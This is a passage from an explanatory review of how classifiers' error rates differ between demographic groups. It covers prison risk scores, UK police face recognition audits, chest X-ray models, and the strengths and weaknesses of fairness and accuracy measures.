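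| FNR, non-white defendants | 43% | 42% |
| FNR, white defendants | 44% | 50% |

One forest has an FPR gap of about 8 points and almost no FNR gap, while the other has the reverse. Cooper and colleagues picked these two out of 1,010 forests because they were extreme, so most pairs would differ less. The three forests with the largest excess of false positives among non-white defendants all came from the same one of the ten splits, which suggests that part of the variation comes from which defendants happened to be in the test set.

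Cooper and colleagues also measured how often two models from different resamples agree about one person. The forests split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the COMPAS defendants, so those predictions were close to a coin toss. The researchers propose letting many models vote and making no prediction when the models disagree too much. With the COMPAS forests, this left about 54% of defendants without a prediction. Error among the rest fell from about 36% to 24%, but the FNR gap, by the usual definition, grew from about 12 points to 27.

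### A comparison across patient subgroups

In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared a random forest and a logistic regression on 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients. Both models were trained on 39,046 admissions to predict which patients would die in hospital. The comparison used AUROC, which measures how well each model ranks patients by risk, rather than its errors at a threshold.

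For each subgroup, Adu Bonsu computed an index that combines the AUROC gap between the models with the subgroup's death rate. A subgroup in which 30% of patients die would score about 0.15 even with no AUROC gap, so a subgroup counts as high priority only if its index is above 0.25 and its AUROC gap is above 0.05.

Nine subgroups had a gap that stood out from the minimum fixed in advance, but only one, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for a reliable result, and its index of 0.19 was below the threshold. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest index, 0.31, but there were too few of them to meet the full rule. In simulations, the method reported too many differences in small samples, and Adu Bonsu warns against ranking subgroups by point estimates alone.

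The two models also differed in overall performance. Logistic regression's AUROC was 0.049 below the best candidate's, more than the study's tolerance of 0.02, so some of the gap in the cardiac group may reflect a weaker model.

### A duty to search

If equally accurate models treat groups differently, a firm that deploys the first accurate model it finds has chosen without comparing the alternatives. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that American law should require firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives. They base this on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because of its effects even when nobody intended to discriminate. The doctrine covers jobs, housing and credit, and courts usually apply it in three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately harms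 a disadvantaged group. The firm can then defend the practice as serving a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less harm.

Black and colleagues want firms to take on more of the responsibility for finding an equally accurate model with less disparate effect. Plaintiffs rarely have the data, the money or access to the firm's development process. Developers already train and compare many candidate models, so comparing them on disparity as well as accuracy adds little work. They also argue that a firm can hardly call its model "necessary" if a reasonable search could have found an equally accurate one with less disparate effect.

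US employment law offers some precedent for requiring a search for less discriminatory alternatives. Soon after the Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in 1971, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had less racial impact. A 1975 Supreme Court decision described finding alternatives as the plaintiff's task, and Congress adopted that framework in 1991. But federal guidelines from 1978 still called for employers who validate a hiring test to make a reasonable search for alternatives.

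Black and colleagues measure discrimination by the gap between groups in selection rate, the share of a group that a model selects, rather than by the gap in error rates. In the three-classifier example, classifier 2 flags 10.6% of group B and 9.0% of group A. If being flagged leads to treatment, classifier 2 has no disparate impact against B by this measure, yet it finds only a quarter of B's sick people. Someone who compared models only by selection rates could therefore choose it.

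They don't promise large improvements. An accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, the same limit expressed by Marx and colleagues' bound. It is also unclear in advance which design choices will reduce a disparity, and the search may cost more than a firm is willing to spend. Their main practical evidence comes from Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to make loan decisions. After a fairly limited search, an independent monitor found models with less disparate impact that performed comparably to the company's own.

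*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum search that a lender with few resources could carry out, which is to compare a few standard types of model before tuning any of them. The researchers, several of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, tried this on American mortgage records from 2021. Ganesh and colleagues are less optimistic about large systems, where training enough models to see the variation can be too expensive.

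### Will a smaller gap last?

When a model has the smallest gap among many candidates on one sample, part of its lead is probably luck. Suppose the candidates' true TPRs in group B have a standard deviation of 3 points around an average of 70%. Measuring a TPR on 100 positives adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A model whose measured TPR is 10 points above the average would then be expected to have a true TPR only about 3 points above it. With 1,000 positives, the expected true lead would be about 8 points. The measured lead overstates the true lead by less when all the models are tested on the same cases, because they share some of the error.

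In a related test on the 65 face classifiers, Ganesh kept only networks that ranked high on four measures, including accuracy for Asian people, and then looked at four new measures, including accuracy for people aged 59 and over. The range of scores narrowed for the new measures of group accuracy and resistance to deliberate attacks, but not for accuracy on a different collection of faces or for the new privacy measure. The narrowing for group accuracy is modest evidence, since both groups came from the same test images and some people belonged to both.

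The usual remedy is to choose the model on one set of people and measure its gap on a separate set. This removes the bias from picking the model that looked best, although the second measurement is still noisy if the group is small. Varying more than the random seed also helps. On Waterbirds, switching the training method usually changed worst-cell accuracy much more than repeating a run did. Black and colleagues recommend varying the whole development process, including the features and the handling of missing data, because this is more likely to produce lasting differences. Researchers have also searched a set of equally good models for a risk tool used in Catalan prisons.

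A model's gap in error rates between groups may look smaller only by luck. That is a better reason to doubt a reported improvement than to skip searching for a model with a smaller gap. If the candidates really are equally accurate, picking one whose gap only looks smaller doesn't reduce accuracy. But the firm may then report the gap as fixed and stop checking.

Cooper and colleagues object instead that choosing one model from the set is itself arbitrary. They prefer to combine many models, which makes each person's prediction more stable. On COMPAS, their combined models still had very different error rates for white and non-white defendants.

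## Audits of systems in use

An audit tests a system whose mistakes already affect people, using cases whose true answers the auditor knows. It measures the actual gap in error rates between groups. But auditors usually cannot retrain the system, so an audit rarely identifies what caused the gap.

### A risk score in Catalan prisons

RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, predicts whether an inmate will reoffend. It is a logistic regression on 43 factors, of which 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as education. The tool sorts inmates into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff take the risk level into account in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole or sentence conditions.

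*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) checks RisCanvi, which predicts whether someone will commit a new offence within five years and go back to prison for it, against what people did after release. A return to prison does not always mean a new offence, because courts are slow and some people return for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Researchers at the Catalan justice department helped turn the legal rules into a labelling program and corrected it until its labels matched theirs. This gave Singh and Castillo outcomes for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. These outcomes are also better evidence than the rearrests that researchers use to judge COMPAS.

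Singh and Castillo propose a set of points systems instead. Each fact about an inmate adds zero or a positive whole number of points, so progress in prison can only lower the score. They considered systems whose training error was within one percentage point of the best. Among these, they searched for the ones with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and found 78. Each inmate gets the lowest score that any of the 78 assigns, so an inmate avoids a flag if any one system predicts "will not reoffend".

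Every system was tested on the 1,881 people released from prison in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. The table also includes CatBoost, a decision-tree method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi, and a single points system trained without the search for smaller gaps.

| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Single points system | Lowest of 78 points systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
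| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| FNR | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| FPR | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Largest FNR gap between groups | 15.0 points | 5.4 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Largest FPR gap between groups | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |

RisCanvi and the lowest-score rule are almost equally accurate, with about 540 errors each. RisCanvi misses about 470 people who reoffend, more than five of every six, and wrongly flags about 70 who don't. The lowest-score rule misses about 170 and wrongly flags about 370. A rule that predicted that nobody would reoffend would also be about 71% accurate.

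About 27% of the people RisCanvi does not flag reoffend, barely below the 29% rate among everyone, so a "will not reoffend" prediction contains very little information for staff. Under the lowest-score rule, about 15% of unflagged people reoffend.

The lowest-score rule has a false alarm rate more than five times that of the system in use, so about 300 more people who would not have reoffended get a flag that could count against them at a parole hearing. Singh and Castillo argue that when a prediction can lead to punishment, doubt should be resolved in the inmate's favour, and they present the rule as a way to do that. It is lenient only compared with the other new models, which wrongly flag more than 40% of the people who do not reoffend. Singh and Castillo also cite reports that prosecutors have used a high RisCanvi score to oppose release after the prison staff had lowered it and explained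 why. They want any replacement tested with the staff who would use it, to see whether their decisions improve.

The 0.5-point FPR gap would probably be larger on other data. On the releases that Singh and Castillo used for training, the same rule had an FPR gap of 14.2 points, compared with 4.9 for RisCanvi. Women made up only about 4% of all releases. If the 2019 group was similar, it had about 70 women, of whom perhaps 45 did not reoffend, so one more false positive among them would raise their FPR by about two points. The difference in overall error rates between the two systems is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in gaps is less certain.

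The comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference, because the two systems use different thresholds and learned from different data by different methods. RisCanvi flags about 8% of people and the lowest-score rule about 40%, which explains part of the difference. RisCanvi would miss fewer people with a lower threshold.

### Face recognition before the UK tests

The best-known audit of error rates by group is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products classified 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly, but they misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

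In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of 189 face-matching algorithms. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, far more than false negative rates did. Many algorithms produced more false positives for East Asian faces, but some from Chinese developers did not, which suggests that the training photographs affect these error rates.

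### The UK police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera. The software scores each custody photograph for similarity and returns the best matches above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 such searches a month, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine the results, which count as intelligence, not evidence.

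The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025, reports the most detailed test of the software. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the version that police use, made by Cognitec. It photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and the TPR is the share of these searches that returned the right person. In another 3,914 the volunteer was not in the database, and the FPR is the share of these that returned any match above the threshold.

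With no threshold at all, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But with no threshold it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is not in the database. The threshold controls how often this happens:

| Threshold | TPR, everyone | FPR, everyone | FPR, white | FPR, Asian | FPR, Black | FPR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
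| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 barely changes the software's overall accuracy, which falls from about 98.7% to 98.1% across both kinds of search. But it raises the FPR for Black women from 1.2% to 9.9%, while the FPR for white people stays close to zero.

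Results by ethnicity alone would also hide large differences by sex and age. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate is 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. By age, the rate at the same threshold is 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people over 41.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches, but the software then misses some groups more often than others. It finds 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people who are in the database. The rate is lowest for Black men, at 83.0%.

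These percentages come from 401 people, each photographed about ten times. The figure of 0.04% for white people probably reflects a single false match in about 1,600 searches, so a ratio such as "a hundred times as high" is very imprecise. The gap itself is not in doubt, because the rate for Black women is 9.9%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2.6 percentage points.

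The volunteers' photographs were also much clearer than most pictures from security cameras, and the test database was about a hundred times smaller than the real one. A larger database contains more strangers who look like the person in the picture, so it should produce more false matches at the same threshold. Poor photographs can change the scores of both true and false matches, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for them.

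### Who gets falsely matched

When a police face search wrongly matches a submitted picture to a stranger's custody photograph, the stranger usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. The number of false matches in each group therefore depends on whom the police are looking for as well as on the software.

The laboratory estimated this by reweighting the searches. When all six groups of men and women were searched for equally often at a threshold of 0.70, Black women accounted for 37% of the wrong top matches and white men for 4%. The next table shows the result when the searches follow the pattern of arrests in England and Wales.

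| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

White men become the largest group among the wrong matches because police arrest so many of them. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the software's bias. Black women's share of the false matches is still about nine times their share of arrests, though, while white men's is less than half of theirs. The table also assumes that the database has equal numbers from each group, which is unlikely to be true of the real one.

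### The dispute over the threshold

Police leaders learned in September 2024, more than a year before the government published the test, that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

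Neither the council nor the Home Office has published figures showing how many of the lost leads were true matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. If the same was true of police photographs, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But blurred or badly lit pictures get lower scores even when the match is right, so the police may also have lost many true matches.

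Both also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office reports that, at that setting, the software returns the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the TPR is 97.4% at 0.85 and reaches 99.0% only at 0.80. The police setting is therefore probably equivalent to 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false matches are large. The Home Office describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

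The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had not heard about the bias either. Its deputy commissioner said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury after a face recognition match. The force later wrote that bias in the technology may have been the cause. Choudhury's picture was in the database because police had also mistaken him for a suspect in 2021, after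 he was attacked on a night out.

### The replacement and the inspection

Police use version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, while the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that the police version is out of date, and the company believes its upgrades have greatly reduced bias.

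The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and the same database. Over a wide range of thresholds, the algorithm found the right person every time and made no false matches, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

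The two products can also be compared at settings where both make mistakes. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's older software returned a false match in 2.7% of searches, and the rate was more than a hundred times as high for Black people as for white people. When the laboratory lowered Idemia's threshold until 5% of searches returned a false match, the rate differed significantly only by age, at 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for people over 41. Since the people and photographs were the same, the gap between Black and white people in Cognitec's results came from the software and not from anything unavoidable about the faces. The test does not show which part of Cognitec's design or training data caused the gap.

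At a very strict threshold, where its overall true positive rate was 95%, Idemia's algorithm identified 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men. A perfect score on clear photographs does not show how the algorithm will perform on security camera images. The 60 Black women in the test account for roughly 590 of the searches without a true match. An algorithm with a false match rate of one in a thousand could easily produce no false matches in that many searches.

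Until a better algorithm is in use, the main protection is the human check. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how well this check works, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account of their report. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

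The 9.9% FPR in the laboratory's figures means that when the right person is not in the database, about one search in ten returns at least one stranger. How many of those searches lead to an arrest depends on the checks, which the inspectors found were sometimes weak.

### A live system with smaller gaps

Police also use live face recognition, in which street cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one such product on video recorded during five police operations in London and Cardiff in 2022. In those operations, the same 401 volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each, among the crowd. The test used a watchlist of 180,000 faces.

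At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some operations, the software recognized volunteers on 89% of their walks when their picture was on the watchlist. The TPR ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. When volunteers' pictures were not on the watchlist, the software raised a false alert on 0.17% of walks. Real watchlists are much smaller than the one in the test, and the laboratory expects the false alert rate to fall in proportion to watchlist size, to about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 faces. The laboratory judged the system equitable at this threshold.

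There were only seven false alerts, from three people, so they provide little support for that judgement. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them, in half of her ten walks, and that an Asian man and a Black man set off one each. False alerts cluster because a person who resembles somebody on the watchlist will still resemble them on the next walk. With so few people affected, a test could miss a large gap between groups.

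At lower thresholds there are more alerts to compare, and the pattern resembles the one in the police database:

| Threshold | False alerts | FPR, white people | FPR, Black people | FPR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 7 | 0.00% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| 50 | 21 | 0.00% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| 45 | 48 | 0.12% | 3.52% | 5.02% |

The differences in false alert rates between groups are statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. Police guidance suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should set off a false alert. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the software would meet that standard overall, at about 1 in 1,900, but not for Black women, at about 1 in 375. At 55, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200, just within the standard, but the uncertainty is as large as the estimate. At the setting police use, the gaps are small in absolute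 terms because few people in any group set off a false alert, but there is no good evidence that they are small in relative terms.

The cause of a difference in TPR is hard to find even when the tester controls most of the conditions. In this test, TPR varied more between operations than between groups, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus. More of the Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day, so part of their slightly higher TPR may come from the light or the position of the cameras.

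Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

The study that drew the most attention to missed diagnoses is by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2021). They trained standard neural networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined. They counted how often a network labelled a sick patient as healthy, which could delay treatment.

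The networks missed disease more often in women, in Black and Hispanic patients, in patients under 20, and in patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They generally missed it even more often in patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The networks were research models, not products used in hospitals, but they were built with the same kind of data and methods that developers of such products use.

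The groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms, as a stricter threshold for those groups would produce. The networks may therefore rank patients about equally well in every group and still miss more disease in some. Differences in how common or severe disease is in each group could have the same effect, for the reasons Corbett-Davies and Goel give.

The X-ray labels can also hide errors, because software extracted most of them from radiologists' original reports. If radiologists overlook disease more often in one group, the collection records some of that group's sick patients as healthy. A network that makes the same mistake is then counted as correct, and the measured gap is smaller than the real one. RisCanvi's auditors could check their labels against legal records, and the face recognition testers knew who every volunteer was. For X-rays, an auditor would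 need a second, more accurate diagnosis of the same patients.

In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, networks whose internal features carried more information about a patient's race, sex or age tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Training methods that discourage networks from encoding this information shrank the gaps on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. On X-rays from other hospitals the improvement often disappeared, and the model with the smallest gap at one hospital often did not have the smallest gap at another.

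## Which measures show the gap

Many measures can replace or supplement overall accuracy, but some are better than others at showing that a classifier does badly in one group. The invented example of three classifiers, each 94.3% accurate, offers a simple way to compare these measures. Classifier 1 has the same error rates in both groups, while classifiers 2 and 3 do badly in the small group B.

| Measure | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
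|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 83.5% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, group B | 83.5% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| F1, everyone | 71.1% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| F1, group B | 71.1% | 24.3% | 60.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy (lowest in any cell) | 70% | 25% | 43% |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0 points | 47 points | 27 points |

The measures that pool everyone barely separate the classifiers. The same formulas, applied within group B, separate them by up to 47 points.

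### Balanced accuracy and F1

Balanced accuracy averages the TPR and 1 minus the FPR, so a rule that never flags anyone scores 50%. This corrects for positives being rare, but group B still supplies only a tenth of each class. B's positives therefore have a weight of 5% in balanced accuracy, compared with 1% in overall accuracy. Replacing classifier 1 with classifier 2 lowers balanced accuracy by 2.55 points because of the extra errors in B and raises it by 1.35 points because of the improvement in A. The net fall of 1.2 points looks trivial.

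Balanced accuracy within a group can still hide which error rate is high. Classifier 1 scores 83.5% in B, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 3%. A classifier that found 97% of the sick and flagged 30% of the healthy would score the same. Balanced accuracy also gives the two kinds of error relative weights that nobody chose. When 10% of people are positive, one miss lowers it as much as nine false alarms.

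*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (Gittlin, 2025) reports both overall balanced accuracy and the lowest balanced accuracy of any group. In one test, on the standard Adult income data set with groups defined by race, Gittlin added artificial positive examples to the training data, trained seven kinds of model, and then gave each group its own threshold to raise overall balanced accuracy. Overall balanced accuracy rose for all seven models, but the worst group's fell for five. For one gradient-boosting model, overall balanced accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.4% while the worst group's fell from 77.4% to 72.9%. Thresholds chosen to help the worst group did no better for that model. Gittlin picked the thresholds on an eighth of the training data, so chance may explain part of the fall. Without the artificial examples, separate thresholds helped the worst group in six of the seven models.

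F1 combines precision and the TPR into one number:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

The three classifiers make 570 errors each, so their F1 scores depend only on how many positives they correctly identify. Classifier 1 identifies 700, and the other two identify 673 each. Which group those people belong to doesn't affect the score.

Another problem with comparing F1 between groups is that the score depends on the base rate. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 3%, F1 is 44% in a group where 2% are positive, 71% where 10% are, and 79% where 30% are, even though a sick person has the same chance of a correct result in all three groups. F1 also changes depending on which class is treated as positive. Classifier 1 has an F1 of 71.1% when "sick" is the positive class and 96.8% when "healthy" is.

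*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* assesses 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should, on average, give the best score to a model with the correct probabilities, and it should either describe only statistical performance or properly weigh the harm of each error. F1 is the only measure that fails both. Balanced accuracy meets the first criterion only if the threshold equals the base rate, a threshold doctors would rarely choose.

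Measures designed for rare classes also give more weight to the larger subgroups within the rare class. Bellinger and colleagues found this for balanced accuracy, AUROC and F1. Across their data sets, AUROC on the full test set correlated at 0.98 with AUROC for the largest subgroup of positives and at 0.55 with AUROC for the smallest. For F1, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.49.

Common remedies for class imbalance, such as duplicating rare cases in the training data, widened the difference between the two AUROC correlations from about 0.44 to about 0.70. Giving each subgroup equal weight in the score narrowed the difference but did not remove it. On a data set for recognizing letters of the alphabet, the weighting cut AUROC from 0.74 to 0.59 because the classifier did poorly on the rare letters. In other data sets, the smallest subgroup was easy to classify, so the weighted score was higher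 than the ordinary one. Bellinger and colleagues tested only random forests, on subgroups they built themselves. The weighting also requires knowing the subgroups.

### The areas under two curves

F1 and balanced accuracy describe a classifier at one threshold, while AUROC and AUPRC summarize its scores over all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR, and it equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the TPR. If a classifier only outputs yes or no, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, so classifiers 2 and 3 would tie on AUROC too.

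Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They rewrote both areas as averages over the positives, using each positive's own score as a threshold:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged).

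The two differ, apart from a constant, only in the division by the share flagged. Suppose a model's ranking improves by one step, so that a positive moves above the negative just ahead of it. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever this happens. AUPRC depends on the place in the ranking:

| Move | Positives down to that place | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10th to 9th | 5 | 50.0% | 55.6% |
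| From 1,000th to 999th | 90 | 9.00% | 9.01% |

When precision falls further down a ranking, as it normally does, fixing a mistake higher up raises AUPRC more than fixing one lower down. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that this always holds, but it can fail. If a ranking begins with nine negatives, followed by eleven positives, a negative and a positive, swapping the last negative with the positive below it raises AUPRC more than swapping the ninth negative with the first positive.

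This extra weight on the top of the ranking matters when groups have different base rates. In a calibrated model, members of the group with the lower base rate mostly get lower scores, so improvements for them raise AUPRC less. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated in one group and that group's base rate shrinks towards zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group.

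They then simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step, a program made 15 slightly shuffled versions of the ranking and kept the one with the best AUROC or the best AUPRC. Selecting on AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting on AUPRC improved it in the group with more positives and worsened it in the other. Each group had only 100 people, so the second had about one positive. The simulation therefore illustrates the mechanism but is too small to give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

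The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four data sets (income, reoffending, law school and hospital patients), with groups defined by sex and by race. Where base rates were similar, the results were mixed. Where base rates differed more, a high AUPRC was associated with an advantage for the group with the higher base rate more often than a high AUROC was. The effect grew with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905), but that correlation is based on eight combinations of data set and attribute.

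A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that recommend AUPRC over AUROC for rare classes. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. The practice continues in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), which uses AUPRC to choose among its classifiers because many abnormalities are rare. McDermott and colleagues would use AUROC for that choice if missing a disease is the worse error, since the positives at risk of being missed have low scores. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

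AUPRC depends on the base rate, as Baygin and colleagues confirm, so a lower AUPRC in one group may only mean that a smaller share of the group is positive. *SubROC* (2025), which describes a method for detecting groups where a model does badly, found that AUROC identified these groups more consistently than AUPRC across different group sizes and base rates.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 leaves it unchanged, even though the classifier may then flag nobody. A similar failure can affect just one group. Suppose a score ranks 90% of positive-negative pairs correctly, whichever groups the two people come from, and a fault then pushes every member of B below every member of A without changing the order within B. The AUROC within each group is still 0.90. With the group sizes of the three-classifier example, the overall AUROC falls only to 0.83, because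 gains for A's positives partly offset losses for B's. At the old threshold, the classifier may flag no one in B. A calibration plot for each group, which compares predicted risks with observed rates, would reveal the fault.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any cell, is 70%, 25% and 43% for the three classifiers, which ranks them clearly. It also depends little on the mix of people in the test set, because it is computed within one cell. Octadion and colleagues tested a related measure, how often a set of predicted labels contains the right one in the worst cell. With a single shared threshold, changing the proportions of the cells in the test set moved the result by at most 3.7 points.

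However, the name is used for several calculations. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses it for the lowest accuracy of any whole group. By that definition, classifiers 1 and 3 tie. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) takes the accuracy of the worst cell for each attribute and averages across attributes, so worst cells at 40% for sex and 80% for race would be reported as 60%.

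The accuracy of a cell of positives is its TPR, and the accuracy of a cell of negatives is 1 minus its FPR, so worst-group accuracy does not measure precision. Suppose a hospital lowers classifier 1's threshold until the TPR is 85% and the FPR is 15% in both groups. Worst-group accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, but precision falls from 72% to 39%, which means most of the patients it flags are healthy.

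Yang and colleagues found this conflict between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision in trained models. They compared 20 training methods on their 12 data sets, more than 10,000 models in all. On the data sets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy also had higher adjusted accuracy, which gives every cell equal weight. But they had lower worst-case precision, and this relationship was strong and nearly linear. Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but it need not hold for every pair of models. A model that ranks cases better can improve on both measures, and a perfect classifier scores 100% on each. The conflict should be sharpest between models that rank cases about equally well but differ in how readily they predict each class.

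There is evidence that much of the difference between models comes from where they place the boundary between classes. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) reports a test in which an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 76.3%. Rescaling its scores by class raised worst-group accuracy to 81.6% without lowering the average. A more flexible version of the rescaling raised it to 89.3%, a 13-point gain from moving the boundary alone, but lowered the average to 94.1%. The paper suggests that robust training methods may also work partly by adjusting predictions, and it proposes comparing models over the whole trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy instead of at one point.

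In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), as in Yang and colleagues' study, models with higher adjusted accuracy had higher worst-group accuracy. They also had a smaller gap between their best and worst groups. The comparisons do not include precision, so they do not test the conflict between precision and worst-group accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy also needs group labels, which a developer may lack. Yang and colleagues asked which measure is the best substitute for deciding when to stop training. For each measure, they chose the stopping point at which it was highest on validation data, without using group labels, and calculated how much worst-group accuracy this lost compared with the best possible stopping point:

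| Measure used to choose | Average loss, six data sets | Loss on CheXpert (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the worse class | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| F1 of the worse class | 5.1 points | 5.4 points |
| AUROC | 8.4 points | 10.4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 30.9 points |

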